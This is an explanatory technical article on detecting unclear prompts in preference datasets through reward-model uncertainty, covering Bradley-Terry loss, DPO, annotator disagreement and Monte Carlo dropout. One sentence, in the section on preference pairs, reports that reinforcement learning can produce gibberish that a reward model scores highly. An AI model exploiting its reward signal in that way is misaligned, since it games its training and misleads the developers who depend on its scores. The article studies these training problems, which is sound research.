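# Using reward model uncertainty to detect ambiguous and underspecified prompts

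## Reward models, uncertainty and the kinds of unclear prompt

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human preferences, then use it in place of human judges when training a language model, so the literature also calls it a proxy model. Some reward models also estimate how uncertain each score is. If a score is uncertain because the prompt leaves unclear what a good response would be, developers could use that estimate to find faulty prompts in a large collection with little effort.

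### Ambiguous, underspecified and incomplete prompts

"When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?", an example from *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026), is ambiguous because "the Giants" could mean a football team or a baseball team, and the answer is different for each. "Recommend a laptop", an example from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), is underspecified. It has one reading, but the best response depends on a budget and a purpose that the user has not given. "Fix the bug in this function" is incomplete if the user doesn't include the function.

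Broadly, an ambiguous prompt has two or more readings that call for different responses, an underspecified prompt leaves out details that the best response depends on, and an incomplete prompt is missing a part. "Unclear prompt" covers all three.

Developers may collect hundreds of thousands of prompts from real users, and they can't go back and ask what each user meant, so annotators have to judge responses to the prompts as written. If one response to the Giants question covers football and the other baseball, the annotator's choice may reflect little more than which sport they follow. For the laptop prompt, the annotator has to imagine a budget. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that annotators may be unable to infer what users really wanted, and may rate an attempt at an answer, even a wrong one, as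 more helpful than a clarifying question. For the prompt with the missing function, that bias would favour a response that invents code and repairs it over one that asks for the code.

Prompts can be incomplete for several reasons. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked a model to compare two data files through Google Drive links, and another who received code for columns that did not exist in the file. Data collection can also make prompts incomplete, because a prompt taken out of a conversation may lose the turn it refers to. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example of a follow-up question that arrives without the previous answer.

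Raw logs also contain many entries that are barely prompts. Zhang and colleagues started with about 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant. Rules on length and unsafe content removed 48.7% of them, and a language model then removed another 39.3%, which were greetings, test strings and fragments that depended on earlier context. Only 5% passed every filter, but the team wanted unusually detailed queries and so removed more than most developers would. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 1.8 million real prompts by purpose in *WildSEEK* and needed a separate "no request" class for greetings and incomplete inputs.

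Estimates of how many prompts are unclear differ by a factor of four, partly because the definitions differ. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets. It marked 18.27% as incomplete and 1.87% as ambiguous, but their "incomplete" category includes "What is the best team in the league?", which is underspecified in the sense above. Herlihy and colleagues found severe underspecification in more than 23% of 600 queries from the OpenAssistant dataset. Zhang and colleagues found critical information missing in over half of 5,000 real queries. The highest figure, more than 75% of 500 queries from the WildChat logs, comes from *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), which sampled only queries of 15 to 100 characters. Short queries leave more out, so this figure is probably too high for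 chat logs as a whole.

Every prompt leaves something out, so any count of underspecified prompts depends on which omissions are included. Herlihy and colleagues use a sensible scale: an omission is critical if a good response is difficult without the detail, and minor if a good response is possible anyway. If the figures from Malaviya and colleagues are roughly right, strict ambiguity is rare, and a detector that works only on questions like the one about the Giants would miss most unclear prompts.

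The line between ambiguous and underspecified prompts is blurry. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, takes a rough test from linguistics: an ambiguous expression has a finite set of fairly clear-cut readings, while the meaning of a vague one, such as "expensive", can shift along a continuum. The test is hard to apply to Huang's own example, "When did we become a unified country?" The question could be ambiguous, with one reading per country, or underspecified, with a single reading that leaves the country out. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, answered as if the country were the United States. The distinction still matters in practice. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that blurs or removes parts of the tasks it sets for AI agents, found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did.

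An open-ended prompt, such as "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?", allows many good responses but can still be perfectly clear. About three quarters of the queries that Malaviya and colleagues examined were open-ended.

An indirect signal from a reward model is attractive partly because language models are only moderately accurate when asked directly whether a prompt is unclear. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle tested ten open-weight models on 855 questions, about half of them underspecified, and the best reached an accuracy of 0.71, or 0.77 on a smaller set that an expert had checked. Models also rarely ask for clarification on their own. In the queries Zhang and colleagues studied, they did so in fewer than 11% of the cases that needed it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models detect when a problem lacks information but underestimate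 how much is missing.

### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

To build the training data, developers sample two responses to a prompt and ask an annotator which is better. They label the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the two form a preference pair. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's final internal representation of the text into a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this design as the default.

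The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to preferences. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of both. If the strength is the exponential of a reward r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network to make the loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), as small as possible on average. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap.

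| Reward gap | Probability of preferring the chosen response | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The reward model gets the pair in the last row badly wrong, and the loss on that pair is about sixty times the loss in the first row.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Each pair shares one prompt, which means the loss never compares responses to different prompts, so a low score is weak evidence of a bad prompt.

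If many annotators label the same pair and a fraction q of them prefer A, the loss is smallest where σ(gap) = q, or gap = log(q / (1 − q)). A 73 to 27 split leads to a gap of about 1, and an even split leads to a gap of 0. An ordinary reward model therefore learns the same gap when everyone finds two responses equally good as when half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

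Reinforcement learning uses preference pairs indirectly, through a reward model. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, note that this can produce gibberish with a high score. The usual remedy, stated in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage, and β sets the weight of the penalty. No human looks at the prompts during this process. If a prompt is unclear, the policy is rewarded for whichever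 guess the reward model scores higher.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For the penalised objective above, one can write the reward of a response as β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the probability that the policy gives the response and π_ref the probability under the reference model. The prompt-only term cancels in a difference, so the expression fits straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss is

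−log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ).

Standard DPO does not account for uncertainty about preference labels. It trains on every pair to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, even when the label depended on how one annotator happened to read the prompt. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a separate reward model to estimate this uncertainty.

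Both methods are now part of a longer sequence. Lambert describes post-training, the work done on a language model after its initial training on text, as instruction tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference pairs matter mainly in the second stage.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data, such as disagreement among annotators, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce.

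Suppose three separately trained reward models estimate the probability that annotators prefer response A to response B. If all three return 0.50, they agree that either response is equally likely to be preferred, and the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If they return 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, the average is still 0.50, but the estimates disagree and the uncertainty looks epistemic. Researchers get multiple estimates by using several models, or by running one model several times with random parts switched off on each pass.

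An ambiguous prompt should produce aleatoric uncertainty, since a thousand more annotators would still disagree about which Giants the prompt meant. Textbooks often call this kind of uncertainty irreducible, but here that is true only if the prompt stays as written, because adding the word "baseball" would remove it. Incomplete prompts may behave differently. A fragment of a conversation can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, and the uncertainty would then be largely epistemic. A search for unclear prompts therefore has to consider both kinds of uncertainty.

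Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice because both estimates come from the same imperfect network. Three models with no training data on a subject may all return 0.50, which looks like purely aleatoric uncertainty. Lee and colleagues computed both estimates on a dataset they had also used for training. The epistemic estimate was low nearly everywhere, as expected on familiar data, and the aleatoric estimate closely followed the reward gap. At least in that setting, the aleatoric estimate added little information beyond the gap.

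### AUROC, precision and recall

A detector of unclear prompts gives each prompt a score, here some measure of uncertainty, and flags those above a cut-off. Take ten prompts, four of them unclear (U) and six clear (C), in order from the highest uncertainty to the lowest:

U, U, C, U, C, C, U, C, C, C

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Pairing each of the 4 unclear prompts with each of the 6 clear ones gives 24 pairs. The unclear prompts rank above 6, 6, 5 and 3 clear ones, so 20 of the 24 pairs are ordered correctly and the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

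Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unclear. Recall is the share of unclear prompts that the detector flags. Both depend on the cut-off.

| Prompts flagged | Unclear among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Top 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when unclear prompts are rare. If each clear prompt in the example were replaced with ten that have the same score, the AUROC would stay at 0.83 and the recall at the middle cut-off would stay at 0.75, but the detector would flag 20 clear prompts along with the 3 unclear ones, and precision would drop to 0.13. Estimates of the share of unclear prompts range from about a fifth to three quarters of a dataset, so a detector that is useful on one dataset could flag too many clear prompts on another.

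### Rival causes of uncertainty

The uncertainty of a reward model attaches to a response, or to a pair of responses. An unclear prompt is one possible cause of it, and a high value may equally come from something else:

- The task may be difficult. If two long proofs answer a well-posed question and one contains a subtle slip, annotators will often miss it and their labels will scatter.
- The subject may be unfamiliar to the reward model. A precise question about the tax law of a small country may resemble nothing in its training data.
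- The choice may be a matter of taste. Lee and colleagues give the case of annotators who like direct answers and annotators who like diplomatic ones.
- The annotator may have made a mistake. Gleave and Irving recall an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended with a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers blamed annotators who, short of time, had favoured copied text as a safe bet for accuracy.
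- Both responses may be equally good. "What is the capital of France?" could hardly be clearer, yet two correct one-line answers should get a reward gap near 0 and a preference probability near 0.50, which is as uncertain as the Bradley-Terry formula can be.

Taste is the hardest of these to distinguish from underspecification. A user who wanted a blunt answer could have asked for one, so every difference in taste could be treated as a missing detail. When Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators invented context about the user, agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. This modest gain suggests that missing context is only one of several sources of disagreement.

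Deleting prompts because of high uncertainty therefore risks deleting the hard and unusual ones too, which may be the most valuable in the collection.

### An early negative result

In an early study of uncertainty in language reward models, Gleave and Irving wanted to know which comparisons were worth paying humans to label. They trained ensembles, groups of reward models that differed in the random starting values of their last layer and in the half of the data each one saw. All members began from the same pre-trained language model, which had 417 million parameters in most experiments. The training set contained 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

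The first experiment was in active learning, where the algorithm chooses its own training examples. At each step it drew 16 random comparisons and was given the label for the one it rated most informative, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried choosing the comparison with the predicted probability closest to even, choosing the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, and following one randomly picked ensemble member. None of these methods did significantly better than random choice.

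To find the reason, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human labels, treated it as an oracle, and drew artificial labels from its predictions, so that they knew the aleatoric uncertainty of every comparison exactly. On these labels, disagreement within the ensemble predicted error poorly. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, which at best explains about 13% of the variance. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model.

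This result is less discouraging for detecting unclear prompts than for active learning, because the weak part was the epistemic estimate. The ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a preference a 70% probability, human labels agreed about 70% of the time. Gleave and Irving also concluded that aleatoric uncertainty varied greatly between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure epistemic uncertainty. That hindered active learning, but an ambiguous prompt should increase aleatoric uncertainty. Their data could not show whether it does, because every prompt asked for a summary of a given text and the prompts could not have differed much in clarity.

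## What unclear prompts do to preference labels

An unclear prompt makes preference labels noisy when annotators fill the gap in different ways. Take the question about the Giants, with one response that covers the football team (response 1) and one that covers the baseball team (response 2). Suppose annotators who think of football prefer response 1 with probability 0.9, and annotators who think of baseball prefer it with probability 0.1. If a share s of the annotators think of football, the share of all annotators who prefer response 1 is

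q = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

A reward model fitted to many such labels learns the gap log(q / (1 − q)).

| Annotators who think of football | Pooled preference for response 1 | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Both groups of annotators have a firm preference, but with an even split their preferences cancel out. With a 60/40 split, the reward model learns to score response 1 slightly higher, and the gap reflects only how many annotators follow football.

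An average preference of 0.50 can come from an even split of readings or from a tie like the one in the capital-of-France example. More detail in the prompt could show which it is. Adding "baseball" to the Giants question would lower the preference for response 1 from 0.50 to 0.10, whereas extra detail would barely change the preference between two correct answers about France. A label on the Giants pair carries 1 bit of uncertainty, the maximum for a two-way choice, and this falls to about 0.47 bits once the reading is known.

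The noise also depends on the responses. If both responses cover football, the annotators can only choose the better football answer, and their labels may agree even though the prompt is still ambiguous. This may be common, because language models often settle on one reading, as Llama did with Huang's question about national unification.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. An annotator's reading of an unclear prompt fits this definition, and so do the annotator's identity and the instructions they followed. In the formal model, a response a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and the annotator picks the response with the higher utility. The training data leave out z, so the reward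 model can learn only an average:

P(a preferred to b) = the probability, over contexts z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counted as half.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's probability of winning a comparison, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to represent any function.

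We can see what this does to an unclear prompt by adding a third response to the Giants example that covers both teams. Suppose 60% of annotators think of football. To each annotator, an answer about only the team they have in mind is worth 1, an answer about only the other team is worth 0, and the longer answer covering both is worth 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, we now assume that annotators always choose the response worth more to them.

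| Response | Average chance of beating the other two | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Football only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both teams | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Baseball only | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The answer that covers both teams is nearly ideal for everyone, but the reward model ranks the football answer first. A comparison records which response won but not by how much, so a narrow loss counts the same as a complete failure. Training on such labels would push a language model towards guessing the most popular reading of an unclear prompt.

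The paper's example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These high-income users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly disadvantages the few users who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, when context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

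Hidden context is less harmful when it adds the same kind of random noise to every response independently, because the learned ranking then generally matches average utility. Careless mistakes by annotators may come close to this condition. Ambiguity violates it, because a reading that makes the football answer more useful makes the baseball answer less useful.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether hidden context has a measurable effect in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of its comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. With one version of the method, the proportion was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The effect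 is clear, but two conflicting sets of instructions across a whole dataset are a much cruder form of hidden context than scattered prompts that can be read two ways.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines real disagreements in two datasets where several people judged each pair of responses. This team is different from the Zhang and colleagues who studied queries to a commercial assistant. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, over about 12,000 pairs. The team treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

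A pair of responses has diverging preferences if annotators disagree about which is better, unless all of them gave only ties or slight preferences. Preferences diverge on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public version of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to get the individual annotations from its creators.

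The taxonomy of ten causes was developed from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
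| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues define task underspecification by responses that address "distinct, valid interpretations of the task", so the category is closer to what the previous section called ambiguity. Their example is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to database software. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints the server's command prompt and waits for input.

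To check the taxonomy, three authors labelled the causes of another 50 pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62 respectively. These values are moderate, and the samples are small. Even with 100 pairs, a measured share of 20% is compatible with a true share of about 13% to 29%.

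Multiplying the shares suggests that underspecification contributes to diverging preferences on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are well below even the lowest estimates of unclear prompts in the previous section, which were about a fifth of a dataset. Differences between the datasets may explain some of the gap, but some unclear prompts probably cause no visible disagreement because both responses interpret the prompt the same way.

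Differences in how underspecification is defined may account for the rest. Malaviya and colleagues include length, format, level of detail and the user's expertise among the things a query can leave out. By that definition, underspecification also causes disagreements over verbosity, format and complexity, and so explains most of the disagreement in the table. That definition seems too broad for a detector, which would have to flag nearly every prompt because few users say how long an answer should be.

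Errors contributed to only 14% and 24% of the disagreements, so most of them were not simple mistakes that more careful annotators would avoid.

### Giving evaluators the missing context

If missing details cause disagreement, supplying those details should reduce it. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by adding context to queries as follow-up questions with answers. For a query about whether coffee is healthy, one such pair was "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." For the cleanest comparison, they kept the responses the same and showed the context only to the evaluators. They measured agreement as the average percentage of judgements that match the majority.

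| Models that wrote the responses | People, without → with context | Language models as judges, without → with context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7 → 75.0 | 68.0 → 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0 → 71.3 | 64.0 → 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3 → 74.0 | 73.2 → 81.0 |

All six figures changed in the expected direction, but none of the three increases for people was statistically significant. Each comparison used 100 examples with three people per example, so a real effect of a few points would have been hard to confirm. Each query came with about nine follow-up questions on average, which is a lot for a person to keep in mind.

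Context also changed which model the automated judges preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini's responses to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39%. With it, they preferred GPT-4o's by 54% to 46%, although they were judging the same responses. Human judges' preferences between the two models hardly changed.

Judging by their written justifications, evaluators relied on surface features such as style, tone and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often when they had context. This suggests that the noise arises because evaluators fall back on these features when a prompt doesn't establish what a good answer would contain. Some of the disagreement over verbosity that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore come from unclear prompts.

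*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposes first specifying a context and then modelling the preference within it. For the Giants question, this would replace one average of 0.50 with two firm preferences in opposite directions.

### Ordinary reward models are decisive about divisive pairs

In theory, an even split among annotators should produce a reward gap near 0. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, using reward models that output a single score. They trained some on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label.

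One model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores to predict a rating directly, gave these average gaps:

| Test pairs | Average reward gap |
|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Significant preferences in both directions | 1.34 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.86 |

The gap on diverging pairs was about three quarters of the gap on agreed ones, and it was slightly larger where annotators disagreed most strongly. The gap was smallest on pairs that annotators agreed were equal. Zhang and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry models were also about as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones.

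Training on every label made the model less confident in general without making it better at recognising disagreement. On MultiPref, it lowered the average predicted probability of the chosen response from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. Using a small score gap to detect diverging preferences gave every single-score model, including two large public reward models, an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Models that predict a distribution of scores did better.

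Majority voting is one reason that labels hide ambiguity. A pair with a three-to-one vote gets the same label as a pair with a four-to-none vote. Adding annotators makes the label more stable and hides the ambiguity further. In the Giants example with a 60/40 split of readings, a single annotator prefers the football response with probability 0.58. The probability that the majority prefers it is 0.65 with five annotators and about 0.95 with 101.

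*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that aggregation leaves a reward model unable to distinguish full agreement from an even split. This is close to true for majority labels but too strong in principle for individual labels, because the fitted reward gap depends on how they split. In practice, a reward model is trained on only a few labels per pair and has to predict preferences on new pairs from general features of the text. Annotators probably split most sharply over visibly different responses, such as a long one and a short one, and a model that has learned an overall preference for long responses will give such pairs a large gap. Searching for unclear prompts by small reward gaps alone would therefore mostly find pairs of similar quality.

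### Whether the labels express preferences at all

The discussion so far assumes that each annotator has a preference, even if it depends on how they read the prompt. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as an annotator misunderstanding it.

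Some annotators in two datasets rated the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. Their ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 comparisons in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, and in 36% of 673 comparisons in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

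Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and response were exactly the same. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common each category is among labels in general. The classification also depends on their judgement of whether the content gave an annotator anything to have a preference about.

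Averaging does not necessarily remove this kind of noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain everything, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. They leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

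Their work suggests a way to separate an ambiguous prompt from an annotator without an opinion. Someone who always thinks of baseball will give the same label a month later, and so will a colleague who always thinks of football, even though their labels differ. A non-attitude shows up as one person giving different answers to the same question. Ordinary preference datasets rarely include repeat labels of the same prompt by the same person, so they can't support this test.

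Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a similar comparison across two formats and found evidence against treating disagreement as a fixed property of a prompt. Two people judged each of 720 HH-RLHF items twice, once by rating the responses separately and once by choosing between them. Disagreement in one format was only weakly correlated with disagreement in the other (0.2), whereas inherently divisive prompts should have caused disagreement in both. The overlap between the items with the largest disagreements in each format was 0.25, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated sets. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may have let annotators apply different standards in each format. Even so, a single disagreement between two annotators is weak evidence that a prompt is unclear.

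Annotators may also fail to notice when a choice they have just made is switched. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between responses and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the rejected response as their choice, and they didn't object in 91% of those trials. People may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, so this doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary.

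Wu then measured how bad labels affect a reward model by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in part of HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss substantial label noise. The average reward gap was more sensitive. For that model, it halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger one, at about 33%. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preference, the small model tended to give longer responses higher scores.

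## Estimating uncertainty by repeated scoring with dropout

An ordinary reward model returns the same score every time it scores the same text, and that score doesn't indicate how reliable it is. Developers could train several models and compare their scores, but this takes a lot of compute. Dropout takes less because it produces many scores from one network.

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network several times, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout. Each pass uses a different random part of the network and gives a slightly different output. The average of the outputs is the prediction,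 and their spread measures the model's uncertainty.

The theory behind this method comes from Gal and Ghahramani, who showed that training a network with dropout before every layer of weights approximates a Bayesian model. Such a model keeps a probability distribution over possible weights rather than one best setting, and each pass with dropout on is like a draw from that distribution. In one test, they fitted small networks to about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for a prediction far outside the data. With dropout off, the network gave a senseless value with no sign of uncertainty. The value was still senseless when they left dropout on, but the predictions varied widely between passes, which indicated that the value was unreliable.

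### From two responses to a distribution

Lee and colleagues at Samsung SDS applied Monte Carlo dropout to reward modelling in a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They started from Llama 2-Chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. They added a linear layer on top of its internal representation of the text, intended to make dropout work better, and then a final layer that returns the reward.

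The training data were 432,750 comparisons from five public datasets, and the loss was the usual Bradley-Terry one. Lee and colleagues went through the data once, because further rounds led to overfitting. The labels record only which response won, so nothing in the training teaches the model about uncertainty or about the clarity of prompts. All the information about uncertainty comes from the way the model scores responses afterwards:

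1. Leave dropout on and score both responses many times.
2. On each pass, subtract the reward of the rejected response from the reward of the chosen one.
3. Describe these differences by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s.
4. Apply the sigmoid function, which turns each difference into a probability that annotators prefer the chosen response.
5. Calculate the uncertainty from the resulting distribution of probabilities.

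Suppose five passes over the two answers to the Giants question give reward differences of 0.1, −0.3, 0.4, 0 and 0.3. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.27. The sigmoid turns the five differences into preference probabilities of 0.52, 0.43, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.57.

If the differences follow a normal distribution, the density of the preference probability p is

f(p) = 1 / [√(2π) s p(1 − p)] × exp( −[log(p / (1 − p)) − μ]² / (2s²) ).

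Every uncertainty estimate from this formula depends only on μ, the average reward gap, and s, how much dropout shifts that gap from pass to pass. Two pairs with the same μ and s therefore get the same estimates, even if one has an ambiguous prompt and the other has two equally good responses to a clear prompt.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The entropy of a two-way choice with probability p is

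H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms it peaks at 0.69 for an even split, which is the same amount as 1 bit, and falls to 0 when the outcome is certain. If P stands for the preference probability, which varies from pass to pass, and E for the average over passes, the two kinds of uncertainty are

aleatoric = E[H(P)],

epistemic = H(E[P]) − E[H(P)].

The aleatoric part is the average entropy within a pass. The epistemic part is the extra entropy from pooling the passes, which is above 0 only if they disagree. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) derived this split. The epistemic part is also the mutual information between the label and the model's weights, or how much one more label would reveal about the weights on average. Woo (2022) derived a formula for it in *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian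 Neural Networks*.

| Preference probabilities across passes | Average | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| The five Giants passes | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The first two rows have the same average and the same total entropy, and only the split between the two kinds differs.

A normal distribution fits the second case poorly. It has a single peak, so with the same mean and standard deviation it puts much of its probability near an even split, where none of the passes were. Using it raises the calculated aleatoric part from 0.20 to 0.37 and lowers the epistemic part from 0.49 to 0.33.

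### The pattern an unclear prompt should produce

An ambiguous prompt should produce the first row of the table if the two responses follow different readings and the reward model has learned that annotators split between them. The gap should then be near 0 on every pass. With the earlier 60/40 split of readings, which gives a probability of 0.58, the aleatoric uncertainty would still be 0.68. An underspecified prompt should give similar results when the responses make different assumptions about the missing details.

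An incomplete prompt that is out-of-distribution could produce something closer to the second row, because training has done little to constrain the score and switching off different units could change it a lot. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) used the same division in its tests, swapping the labels on some training pairs to simulate aleatoric uncertainty and using out-of-distribution data to simulate epistemic uncertainty. But label swaps are only a rough stand-in for ambiguity, because they add noise to pairs regardless of the prompt.

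Aleatoric uncertainty therefore looks like the right quantity for ambiguous prompts, but the formulas make it almost inevitable that it follows the reward gap, as Lee and colleagues found on Anthropic-Helpful, one of their training datasets. On any single pass, the aleatoric uncertainty is just the entropy of the sigmoid of the gap:

| Reward gap, positive or negative | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|
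| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

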